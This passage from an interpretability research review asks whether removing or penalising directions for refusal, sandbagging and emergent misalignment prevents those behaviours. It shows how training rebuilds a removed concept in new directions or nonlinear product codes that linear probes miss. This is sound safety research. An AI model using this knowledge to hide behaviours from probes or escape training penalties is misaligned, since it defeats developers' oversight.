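The constructed direction was nearly orthogonal to the difference of means between honest and sandbagging activations, with a typical cosine of 0.05. Still, in three of the six models, the two directions restored similar accuracy at the same layer. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the number of free dimensions. Forty questions with four possible answers fix 160 logits, while the activations have at least 3,584 dimensions, so more than 3,400 remain free for choosing a vector. They did not test whether the resulting activations stay near natural ones.

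Two orthogonal directions can come from a single mechanism, since each can have a cosine of 0.7 with the same underlying score. But the directions were not interchangeable in two fine-tuned models, where the constructed direction restored accuracy to 0.72 and 0.82, while the difference of means left it at 0.03 or below.

The same training procedure can also give different vectors each time. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines steering vectors that make a model treat a codename as the thing it stands for, such as a city or a mathematical function. Vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real concept minus the average for the codename. For cities, this difference vector also worked well when added in early layers.

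In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with three methods and traced their effects through the rest of the network. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they found a set of about a tenth of the connections between the model's components that carried at least 85% of the effect. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set based on one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets of twice the size carried less than 10% of the effect.

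This suggests that the different vectors feed into one pathway rather than separate copies of refusal. The code vectors are consistent with this, since they were orthogonal at layer 8 but led to similar activations at layer 16. A penalty later in the pathway might therefore cover more alternatives than one at the layer where the vectors enter. The overlap does not guarantee this, because two vectors can pass through the same component along different directions.

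### The geometry of refusal

Refusal is the behaviour for which researchers have searched most systematically. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control it in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They describe these regions as concept cones. A cone consists of all sums

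λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which the b's are orthogonal vectors of length one and the λ's are non-negative and not all zero. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew. Within the Qwen family, the larger models supported cones of higher dimension. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the same definition to truthfulness.

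A single linear score is enough to produce a cone, so finding a cone does not by itself show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose that the edges of the cone are orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, and that each has cosine a with the score's direction w. A unit vector λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N in the cone, where no λ is negative, then has cosine a(λ₁ + … + λ_N) with w. Because the squares of the λ's add up to one, their sum is at least one, so every direction in the cone affects the score at least as much as the b's do. The direction in the middle has √N times their effect. With five dimensions, a can be as high as 0.45. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the b's tend to degrade first, as expected if a single score produces the cone.

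Removing a direction tests the single-score account more strictly than steering does. If refusal depended only on a signal along w, removing a direction whose cosine with w is 0.45 would leave 80% of that signal. Yet removing a single direction from the cone often stopped the model from refusing. Either a modest drop in the score is enough to prevent refusal, or refusal depends on more than one component of the activation.

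Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore introduced a stricter condition than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer under study.

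They found several refusal directions that nearly satisfy this condition, both with one another and with the difference-of-means direction. Directions found later in the search had less effect. The growing list of constraints may have made the optimisation harder, or the models may contain only a few such directions.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one, with diminishing returns after the fourth. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But a single score could give the same pattern, because removing its orthogonal parts one at a time would also weaken it gradually. They also optimised every direction towards the same target outputs, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

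Joad and colleagues instead varied the reason for refusing. Their eleven categories include harmful requests, tasks beyond a model's abilities, questions that treat the model as human, requests that lack necessary information, and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. Directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to directions for missing abilities or missing information.

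The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are weaker evidence of a common refusal component than they seem. For ten of the eleven categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two difference vectors then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories share nothing specific to refusal.

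Better evidence is that steering along any of the directions raises refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Joad and colleagues measured this on 100 prompts of each kind, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the steering strengths in their main results, most refusal rates were above 90%, which left little room for the directions to differ. However, they report that refusals of both kinds also rose together at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. Some directions produced terse expressions of confusion, others reminders that the model is not human, and others moral or legal objections.

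Removing directions had less uniform effects. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test set, while removing a direction estimated from all categories together stopped 81%. A single category's direction was thus enough to produce refusal, but most refusals did not depend on it. Joad and colleagues write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their results for the mixed set, where removing the main safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model.

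They used SAE latents to explain why such different directions have similar steering effects. For each category, they ranked latents by how much more often they activated on refused prompts than on answered ones. A small set of latents ranked highly in every category. Many more ranked highly in only one or a few categories, and these matched particular topics or styles of refusal. A weighted sum of a category's top latents typically had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with that category's refusal direction. The eleven directions may therefore be different combinations of largely the same latents.

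Interpreting steering vectors with an SAE can give misleading results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* When they put the steering vector into the SAE, four of the five most active latents were the same as for a vector of zeros. The steering vector was so much shorter than an ordinary activation that the encoder's constant term dominated the result. Joad and colleagues avoid this problem by encoding activations from prompts.

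Mayne and colleagues identify a second problem, which does affect the shared core. A steering vector can work partly by lowering the activation of some latents, and in their example about half of the relevant latents were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. Joad and colleagues selected only latents that are more active on refused prompts, so their core omits any that refusal suppresses.

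### Directions that work and directions the model uses

All these searches change an activation and observe the output, so they show that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues found an example in factual recall, where changing an activation along one direction in an MLP creates a new pathway for the fact. This change has approximately the same effect as a small edit to the MLP's weights, and such edits can change the fact a model states even when made in layers that do not appear to store it.

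The objective of a search affects how often this happens. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to have the largest possible effect and compared each with copying the whole activation at the same place, which transfers only what the network itself computes there. The trained direction had the larger effect at most places in the network, sometimes even where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. When they instead trained directions to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. The refusal searches of Wollschläger and colleagues also favour larger effects, so the strength of some of their directions may come from the search.

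Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether inputs can change the activation along one of their independent directions without steering. Specially optimised text reduced the activation's component along that direction. This is stronger evidence than steering alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary text has the same effect.

A direction that the model does not use can still provide a way around a training penalty. Steering shows that the later layers respond to it, so training would only need to make the earlier layers write along it. None of these searches measured how difficult that would be. A vector that works only at nearly three times the original length would probably be harder to use this way than one that works at normal length.

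Adding every known alternative to the penalty is impractical. For the 800 code vectors, the penalty would have to cover 39% of the dimensions at layer 8. It would also penalise whatever else the model represents in those dimensions, and it could still miss directions the search did not find.

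## Removing known features and measuring what remains

Removal experiments measure how much a model depends on a direction in ordinary use, which steering does not. They can also reveal backups. If a model has two separate ways to produce a behaviour, the behaviour should persist if either one is removed, but not if both are.

### Joint ablation

Joint ablation compares the effect of removing several features together with the effects of removing each alone. Suppose that removing feature A lowers a model's harmfulness score by 4, removing feature B also lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 6. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is

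R = 6 / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

If the effects added up, removing both would lower the score by 8 and R would be 1. The actual drop is 2 smaller because the effects overlap, and either removal alone causes the shared damage.

Researchers often call a ratio below 1 redundancy, but backups produce a ratio above 1. In the examples below, features h₁ and h₂ both have the value 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0.

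| Readout | Effect of removing h₁ | Effect of removing h₂ | Effect of removing both | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h₁ × h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(h₁, h₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | unbounded |

With the product, the output needs both features, so removing the second after the first does no further damage. With the maximum, either feature can fully replace the other, so only removing both has any effect. A ratio below 1 can also occur when two entries in a list of features have the same direction, because projecting out the first leaves nothing for the second projection to remove.

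In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied joint ablation to Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that treats the genes in a single cell as tokens. The experiment used eight groups of three SAE latents, with one latent each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the groups, all three latents came from the same biological process. Kendiukhov set the latents in each group to zero in every combination, on 200 cells each time, and measured the change in latents at layer 17.

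The effect of removing features together, divided by the sum of their individual effects, averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same process. If each feature had an effect of 1 alone, a pair would have an effect of about 1.5 and a triple about 1.8. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94% of 5,000 measurements and larger in seven. Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of the information. But if the features were backups for one another, ratios above 1 should have been common. The three features come from successive layers, so a simpler possibility is that the earlier ones help activate the later ones.

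Kendiukhov measured the effects with Cohen's d, which may also have lowered the ratios. The description of the method does not specify which standard deviation Cohen's d divides by. If it is the standard deviation of the change across cells, and two removals cause independent changes, each with mean m and standard deviation s, then the joint change has mean 2m but standard deviation √2·s. R is then 1/√2, or 0.71, even though the changes add up perfectly. For three removals, R is 1/√3, or 0.58. Both values are close to the reported ones. The one triple that combined two different processes, DNA repair and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, so the low ratios are not specific to features with related meanings.

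In a study of language models, by contrast, the effects of removing individual SAE latents were close to additive. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents on each prompt and removed random subsets of them at one layer of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They fitted a model that sums the latents' individual effects and tested it on subsets not used in the fitting. Across six behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement and recalling facts, the predicted ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true one. Geneformer's ratios may therefore not carry over to language models.

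Their measure of the remaining interaction squares each term, which removes its sign, so it does not distinguish backups from steps in a pathway. For example, a sum of individual effects leaves one third of the variance unexplained for both the product and the maximum in the table. The experiment also left every other latent in place, so it could have missed backups outside the selected 16. Additivity was much weaker when Ma and colleagues combined steering directions on a benchmark of exam questions. The correlation was 0.59, and it rose to 0.78 when they included interactions between pairs.

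### Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues found more direct evidence of compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed the output of one attention layer while a language model recalled a fact, another layer contributed more to the answer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units and so might encourage a network to build backups.

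Some of this self-repair does not require a second copy of the fact. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and a later MLP subtracts 1 in response, leaving 2. Removing the attention layer's contribution also stops the MLP's subtraction, so the total is 0. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no other component supplies the fact.

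*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair across ordinary text. For each attention head, it compared the head's direct contribution to the logits with the change in the logits when the head's output was replaced by its output on a different input. In many heads in later layers, the change was smaller than the direct contribution, which means the model partly compensated for the replacement. This happened even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, a small open model. Only the final rescaling follows that layer, so the rescaling must cause the compensation there.

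Self-repair happens during a single run, with fixed weights, so it differs from re-encoding during training. It can make a component look unimportant when a researcher removes only that component. Removing the component together with its suspected backup is a better test, because if the backup is real, the joint effect should exceed the sum of the separate effects.

### Removing directions one at a time

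A researcher can also keep removing directions until no linear probe can detect the concept. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects the classifier's direction out of every activation. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats these steps until the classifier does no better than chance.

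The number of rounds of projection is a poor measure of how many copies of a concept a network holds. Suppose k coordinates each hold the concept c plus independent noise of equal size. The best classifier points along (1, …, 1), and projecting out this direction removes c from all k coordinates in one round.

Removing even a single copy of a concept can also take several rounds. In an earlier example, the first coordinate held c + n, where n is noise, and the second held n alone. The best classifier points along (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves both coordinates equal to (c + 2n)/2, so a second classifier can still predict c, though less accurately. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), would have removed the concept in one round.

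New probes succeeded after Punglia and colleagues removed ten language directions, but for the same reason, this result does not show how many copies there were.

### Incomplete lists of latents

An SAE supplies a whole dictionary of directions, but it may not avoid this repeated search because the dictionary depends on the SAE's random initialization. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same Llama-3-8B activations from different initializations, and only about 30% of the latents recurred.

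The latents that seem most important can be even less reproducible than latents chosen at random. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. They counted a latent as matched if some latent in another SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

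Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions and at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that component with a single latent or with several that are only partly aligned with it. For example, one SAE might build the activation (12, 0, 0) as

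10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0),

while another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) in the same way. Both are exact, but the cosine between a latent in the first SAE and one in the second is only 0.36. Removing one latent from the first SAE leaves (6, −8, 0), whose second component was never in the original activation.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation in four models. Removing only the parts of the top latents outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The latents ranked highly mainly because removing one disrupted a cancellation inside the SAE. A list of top latents chosen this way can therefore change almost completely between SAEs for the same model.

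Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It did not stabilise the rest of the dictionary, where only 44–68% of latents recurred. The correction was less necessary in the two Gemma-2 models, whose top latents already recurred about 90% of the time.

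Delisle and Tan summarise a 2026 study in which Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces spanned by the latents largely recur across SAEs trained from different random starts, even where individual latents do not. For instance, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. A penalty on the plane would then depend less on the random start than a penalty on either SAE's latents.

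One SAE can also split a concept across several latents, which Zhang and Wang (2026) call feature sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. The latents have nearly the same decoder direction, so they add nearly the same vector to the reconstructed activation, but their encoder directions differ and they are active in different contexts. For example, an SAE might learn one latent for colour near gendered words and another for colour elsewhere.

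Standard SAE training does little to prevent this. If two latents had the same encoder direction, they would always be active together, and merging them would reduce the number of active latents without reducing accuracy. Merging two latents that share a decoder direction but are active in different contexts would not reduce that number. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and found near-duplicate decoder directions concentrated among the latents that account for most of the activation. In the median SAE, the top quarter of latents by activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average. Not all near-duplicates are shards, since only 21.5% of the pairs were active at largely separate positions.

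In Pythia-160M, for example, one latent was active on *the* and another on possessives such as *whose*. They were active 316 and 57 times, but together only seven times. Their encoder directions had a cosine of 0.21, and their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction at positions where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the logit of the same chosen word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the output had a cosine of 0.94.

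Penalizing one shard's activation, as researchers do with selected latents during fine-tuning, has no effect where only the other shard is active. Projecting out the first shard's decoder direction also removes part of what the second shard adds, but with a cosine of 0.74 between the two directions, about 67% of the length of the second shard's vector remains.

These duplicates in the dictionary do not imply that the model has separate directions that can each sustain the behaviour when the other is removed. The two Pythia latents have similar effects because they write along overlapping directions, which later layers may treat as one signal. A better SAE, or a penalty on a whole subspace, can fix an incomplete list of features, but neither removes a backup direction outside that subspace.

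### One job per neuron

Researchers can use neurons as a list of features without training a second model. A neuron here is one entry of an MLP's hidden vector, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In late 2026, two groups argued that researchers had been mostly wrong to consider neurons hard to interpret. Researchers had long held that view because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

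In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a different Qwen model have either one function or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect.

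In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of the AI company Anthropic examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name John for two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

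Even if each neuron has only one job, many neurons can share the same job. For example, if 100 neurons each supply 1% of the component along a direction v, silencing any one of them leaves 99% of the signal. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement, which is few for a language model but still far more than one.

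The number of neurons in use also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

A penalty on v covers any number of neurons that write along v, but constraining the behaviour is harder when the neurons write along different directions that can each support it. Shone and Dunlap report that models recall facts through several paths, which makes this harder case plausible for factual knowledge.

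### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment provides some of the best evidence that a single direction can account for most of a behaviour. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a direction taken from one model eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in other models trained on different data. If those models had strong backup representations of the misalignment, most of it should have survived.

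*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a similar overlap among attention heads. It ranked heads by their contribution to each model's misalignment direction, and three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. Activations at those locations were also partly interchangeable across models.

All the models in the transfer experiments were fine-tuned versions of one released model, so their shared starting point may explain much of the similarity. This matters less to a developer protecting one model than to someone looking for a universal direction.

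The effect of removing a direction also depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found high similarity among models trained on advice or general conversation, but low and sometimes negative similarity between those models and ones trained on code. In an experiment with Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, removing a direction learned from insecure code increased misalignment in a version trained on bad medical advice, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Penalizing a direction learned from one dataset could therefore fail to reduce misalignment, or even increase it, in a model trained on another.

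Fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily write the shared direction into the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* highlights a result from Soligo and colleagues in which the fine-tuning update wrote along a single direction, which had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference of means between misaligned and aligned activations. Removing the difference of means from the update lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers apparently produce the shared direction from what the update writes, so a penalty might again catch more at a later layer, as with the code vectors.

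In the transfer experiments, the researchers removed the direction after fine-tuning. The results show how much the fine-tuned models relied on it, but not whether they would have learned the same behavior another way if the direction had been blocked from the start.

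## How training rebuilds a removed concept in a small network

Fel and colleagues studied what happens when training continues after a direction has been removed, using networks small enough to derive the weight updates by hand. The removed concept came back in these networks, and its return did not require an existing backup.

### A two-layer model

Each input x consists of several core features x_c and one unwanted feature x_u. All of them help predict the target y, and x_u differs from the others only in that the developer does not want the model to use it. An encoder matrix W computes the activation z = Wx. The column of W that multiplies x_u, written W_u, is the direction along which the network encodes the unwanted feature. A linear head w then turns the activation into a prediction.

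The network first trains without any constraint until it uses x_u. The experimenter then inserts a projection P between the encoder and the head, which deletes the components of z along the directions that encode x_u. From then on,

h = Pz and ŷ = w·h.

Training continues with P fixed, while W and w can change. With a linear head, an infinitely strong penalty on the same directions would produce the same training dynamics, so the results also apply to fixed penalties in that limit.

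As a stand-in for pretraining, Fel and colleagues assume that x_u starts with a direction separate from those of the core features. A two-layer linear network trained from small random weights would not satisfy this assumption, because it would encode everything along one direction.

### The gradient under a projection

Let δ be the rate at which the loss on one input rises with the prediction ŷ. For the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)², δ is the error ŷ − y. Since P is symmetric, ŷ = (Pw)·(Wx). Raising the entry of W in row i and column j by a small amount ε therefore raises ŷ by ε(Pw)ᵢxⱼ. It raises the average loss by ε(Pw)ᵢE[δxⱼ], where E is the average over inputs. Gradient descent moves each weight the opposite way, so the column for the unwanted feature changes at the rate

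dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E[δx_u].

By the same reasoning, the head changes at the rate −PW E[δx].

Both updates are products with P, so neither has a component along the removed directions. The old encoding of x_u remains unchanged in z, but the head no longer receives it.

A new encoding of x_u starts to grow immediately after the projection. Before the projection, the trained network's error δ is uncorrelated with x_u. The projection removes the term β_u x_u from the prediction, where β_u is the best linear coefficient for x_u. If the features are independent and have variance one, E[δx_u] jumps from 0 to −β_u, and W_u begins to grow at the rate β_u Pw. This rate does not depend on how much of x_u remains after the projection, so the new encoding grows even if the projection is perfect. If the projection is imperfect, the new encoding starts from what remains, but its growth rate hardly changes.

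The new encoding grows along Pw, the part of the head that survives the projection. The head already reads the core features through this part. If the projection removed everything the head reads, Pw would be zero and W_u would stop changing, but the head would also lose the core features. The other way to prevent rebuilding is to use a task that does not reward the unwanted feature, so that β_u is zero.

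A two-dimensional example shows the whole process. Let y = x_c + x_u, with two independent features of variance one. The encoder starts with z = (x_c, x_u), the head is w = (1, 1), and the projection deletes the second coordinate. If the head stays fixed, the activation after training for a time t is

z = (x_c + (1 − e⁻ᵗ)x_u, x_u).

The prediction is the first coordinate of the projected activation. It falls to x_c when the projection begins, then rises back towards x_c + x_u, although the second coordinate never changes. In a simulation by Fel and colleagues, the correlation between x_u and the first coordinate rose from 0.02 to 0.61, reaching 0.32 after a fortieth of the time shown.

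When trained to convergence, the model relies on x_u as much as it did before the removal. Stopping early can preserve some of the benefit if the core features partly predict x_u. Early in training, the model recovers lost accuracy both by rebuilding x_u and by putting more weight on the core features correlated with it. It shifts that weight back to x_u only later.

Fel and colleagues solved a simplified version of these equations. If x_u has a correlation of 0.95 with a combination of core features, training can stop when only 2% of the extra loss remains and the model has regained 53% of its reliance on x_u. If x_u were independent of the core features, the model would have regained 86% of its reliance by the time 2% of the extra loss remained. This advantage shrinks quickly at lower correlations, so early stopping helps little when the unwanted feature provides information that no other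 feature does.

### Entanglement with the core features

An obvious response, removing the new encoding as well, can leave the model unable to use the core feature. In the example, training ends with z = (x_c + x_u, x_u), so x_u now moves the activation along (1, 1). If a new projection removes this direction instead of the old one, the activation becomes (x_c/2, −x_c/2). This still contains the core feature, but it is orthogonal to the head (1, 1), so the prediction is zero for every input.

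*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a general formula for this kind of damage. If the unit directions of two features have cosine ρ, projecting out one leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. Here ρ² is one half, so half the squared length survives, but the remaining component happens to lie where the head cannot read it.

Part of the damage comes from using an orthogonal projection. A slanted (oblique) projection can delete the direction (1, 1) and keep (1, 0) exactly, which would leave (x_c, 0) and a prediction of x_c. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the smallest linear edit that removes a concept is usually oblique. But to separate directions with cosine ρ, an oblique projection has to lengthen some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.4 in the example and rises steeply as ρ approaches 1, so noise in the layer can grow considerably.

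Entanglement also decreases as the head continues to train, at least in the toy networks. The directions for the core and unwanted features slowly separate, and late removal does less harm than early removal.

### Residual networks

In a residual network, more of the weights can take part in the rebuilding. Suppose the projection acts on the residual stream after one of the layers, here called blocks. Every block before the projection receives a gradient through the stream itself, without having to pass through the blocks in between. For a block that ends in a linear map, and with the later layers approximated as linear, this part of the update is

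−(Pw) E[δg]ᵀ,

where g is the input to that map and w is now the combined effect of all the later layers. It has the same form as in the two-layer model. Any block with information about x_u in its input is therefore pushed to write it along Pw.

The guarantee that the old encoding stays frozen now covers only the final linear map of the last block before the projection. Earlier blocks can still write x_u along the removed directions, and a later block can read it and copy it to other directions before the projection. In a transformer, attention can also copy x_u from another token position.

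Blocks after the projection can write along the removed directions again because they add to the full stream. Keeping those directions empty would require a projection at every later layer. *LEACE* introduces a stricter procedure called concept scrubbing, which fits a separate erasure at each layer in turn.

### Refitting the projection

If training rebuilds the concept in a form that a refitted linear probe can detect, refitting the projection too seems natural. Fel and colleagues tested this on a binary classification task with six core features and one unwanted feature, all independent. Their small residual network had a 32-dimensional stream, one ReLU block before the projection, another after it, and then a linear head.

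The direction removed at each refit was that of the covariance between the activation and x_u. The direction of the best linear probe had a cosine of only 0.27 to 0.52 with this covariance direction. Projecting out the probe direction instead left x_u perfectly readable by a new linear probe and did not change task accuracy, so the network had nothing to rebuild.

The table shows the results for different intervals between refits. R² is the share of the variance in x_u that a linear probe can predict, measured just before a refit if there was one. Accuracy just after a new projection shows whether the model still depends on a linear encoding. The last column gives the best possible accuracy without and with x_u. These values differed slightly between two versions of the experiment.

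| Refits | Random seeds | Linear probe R² | Accuracy just after a new projection | Best accuracy without and with x_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.00 | 0.57–0.60 late in training | 0.608 and 0.792 |
| Every 20, 50 or 100 steps | 1 | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.652 and 0.806 |
| Every 10 steps or fewer | 1 | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.652 and 0.806 |
| Every 20 steps | 5 | 0.12–0.27 late in training | 0.79 | 0.608 and 0.792 |

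With slow refits in the single-seed experiment, the linear encoding returned each time. Each new projection lowered accuracy to about 0.50, well below the accuracy possible from the core features alone, because the rebuilt encoding shared its direction with those features.

With fast refits, the projection left almost nothing about x_u that a linear probe could detect. But accuracy stayed at 0.80, which is only possible if the model still used x_u. A nonlinear probe could predict x_u with an R² of 0.99. The part of the activation that carried x_u nonlinearly had grown from 4% to about 29% of the activation's typical size.

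The outcome depends on how fast the two encodings grow. The head can use a linear encoding immediately, so the gradient that builds it is large from the start. A nonlinear encoding grows slowly at first because it is of little use until the block above learns to decode it, and decoding it barely reduces the loss while the encoding is weak. However, each refit deletes the linear encoding and leaves the nonlinear one, which can continue to grow.

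The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is unreliable. In the five-seed experiment, with refits every 20 steps, the linear encoding dominated for about the first 500 steps, then every run switched to the nonlinear one. By step 800, accuracy after a new projection was within 0.01 of the best possible. The evidence is therefore stronger for the order of events than for any particular refit interval, and a short test with slow refits could miss the switch.

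Training a probe as an adversary alongside the network is similar to continually refitting the probe, and it can fail even with linear classifiers. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a case in which the task and the concept are correlated among the examples hardest to classify. An encoder that keeps the unwanted feature can then do as well against the probe as one that drops it, while separating the task's classes by a wider margin, so it scores better on the combined objective.

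### A product that linear probes cannot read

The nonlinear encoding that grows under fast refits is approximately a product of the unwanted feature and the core features. The earlier example of a concept c stored as h = (s, cs), with s now as the core feature, shows why linear probes miss it. The activation has four equally likely values:

- (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when c = +1
- (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when c = −1

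Both pairs have the mean (0, 0), so any linear score w·h + b has the same average for both values of c. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if the class means are equal. Averaging a linear predictor's scores within each class can't raise its expected convex loss. If the class means are equal, the averaged scores are also equal, which makes them a constant guess.

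The theorem applies to loss, but not to every measure of performance. For example, the rule that c is positive when h₁ + h₂ is above 1 gets three of the four points right, although ordinary probe training would not find it because a constant already minimises the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC can also differ from chance when the class means are equal. A score slightly above 0.5 after a linear erasure therefore does not by itself show that the erasure failed.

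A nonlinear layer can recover c with the function

m(a, b) = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|),

which has the sign of the product ab and the size of the smaller input. For all four points, m(h₁, h₂) = c. Since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), four ReLU units are enough to compute it.

The function m also explains how the network produces the code. Suppose a ReLU unit receives input a from the core features and input b from the unwanted feature. The part of ReLU(a + b) that changes sign with b is ½b + ½m(a, b). If a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, m(a, b) is uncorrelated with b, so the projection removes the linear term ½b and leaves the product-like term ½m(a, b).

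A ReLU layer that mixes the two kinds of feature therefore contains some of this code before any training. In an untrained network with the covariance direction removed, a nonlinear probe could still predict x_u with an R² of about 0.95. Training with frequent refits strengthened the code and taught the next block to use it. Because a nonlinear probe can succeed even without training, its success after a linear erasure is not evidence that training moved the concept. The model's accuracy just after a new projection is a better test. If it exceeds the best accuracy possible without x_u, the model must still be using x_u.

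A linear head cannot use the code. The covariance between its output w·h and x_u is w·Cov(h, x_u), and the projection makes Cov(h, x_u) zero, so the output is uncorrelated with x_u for every w. Fel and colleagues confirmed this by deleting the block above the projection and refitting every 10 steps. A nonlinear probe still predicted x_u with an R² of 0.93, but accuracy fell to 0.50. Putting the projection directly before a linear readout therefore prevents the model from using the code, though in these runs the repeated refits also stopped it from using the core features.

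### Which probe detects which encoding

Each encoding needs a different probe. In the last row of the table, the encoder stops representing the concept, which the projection theory does not predict.

| Result of training | Refitted linear probe | Nonlinear probe at the same layer | Linear probe after the next nonlinear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept moves to a new direction | detects it | detects it | usually detects it |
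| Concept moves into a product code | fails | detects it | detects it if that layer decodes the product |
| Concept disappears from the layer | fails | fails | fails unless it arrives by another route |

Fel and colleagues found examples of all three outcomes in image classifiers, but they do not claim the list is complete. A network might spread a concept over several layers or token positions, where a probe at one position would miss it. It might also combine the concept with more than one core feature. If the activation is (s, t, cst), where t is another independent feature equal to +1 or −1, no single coordinate and no product of two coordinates is correlated with c. Only the product of all three recovers it. A probe limited to pairwise products would therefore miss c, although a flexible nonlinear probe could learn to recover it.

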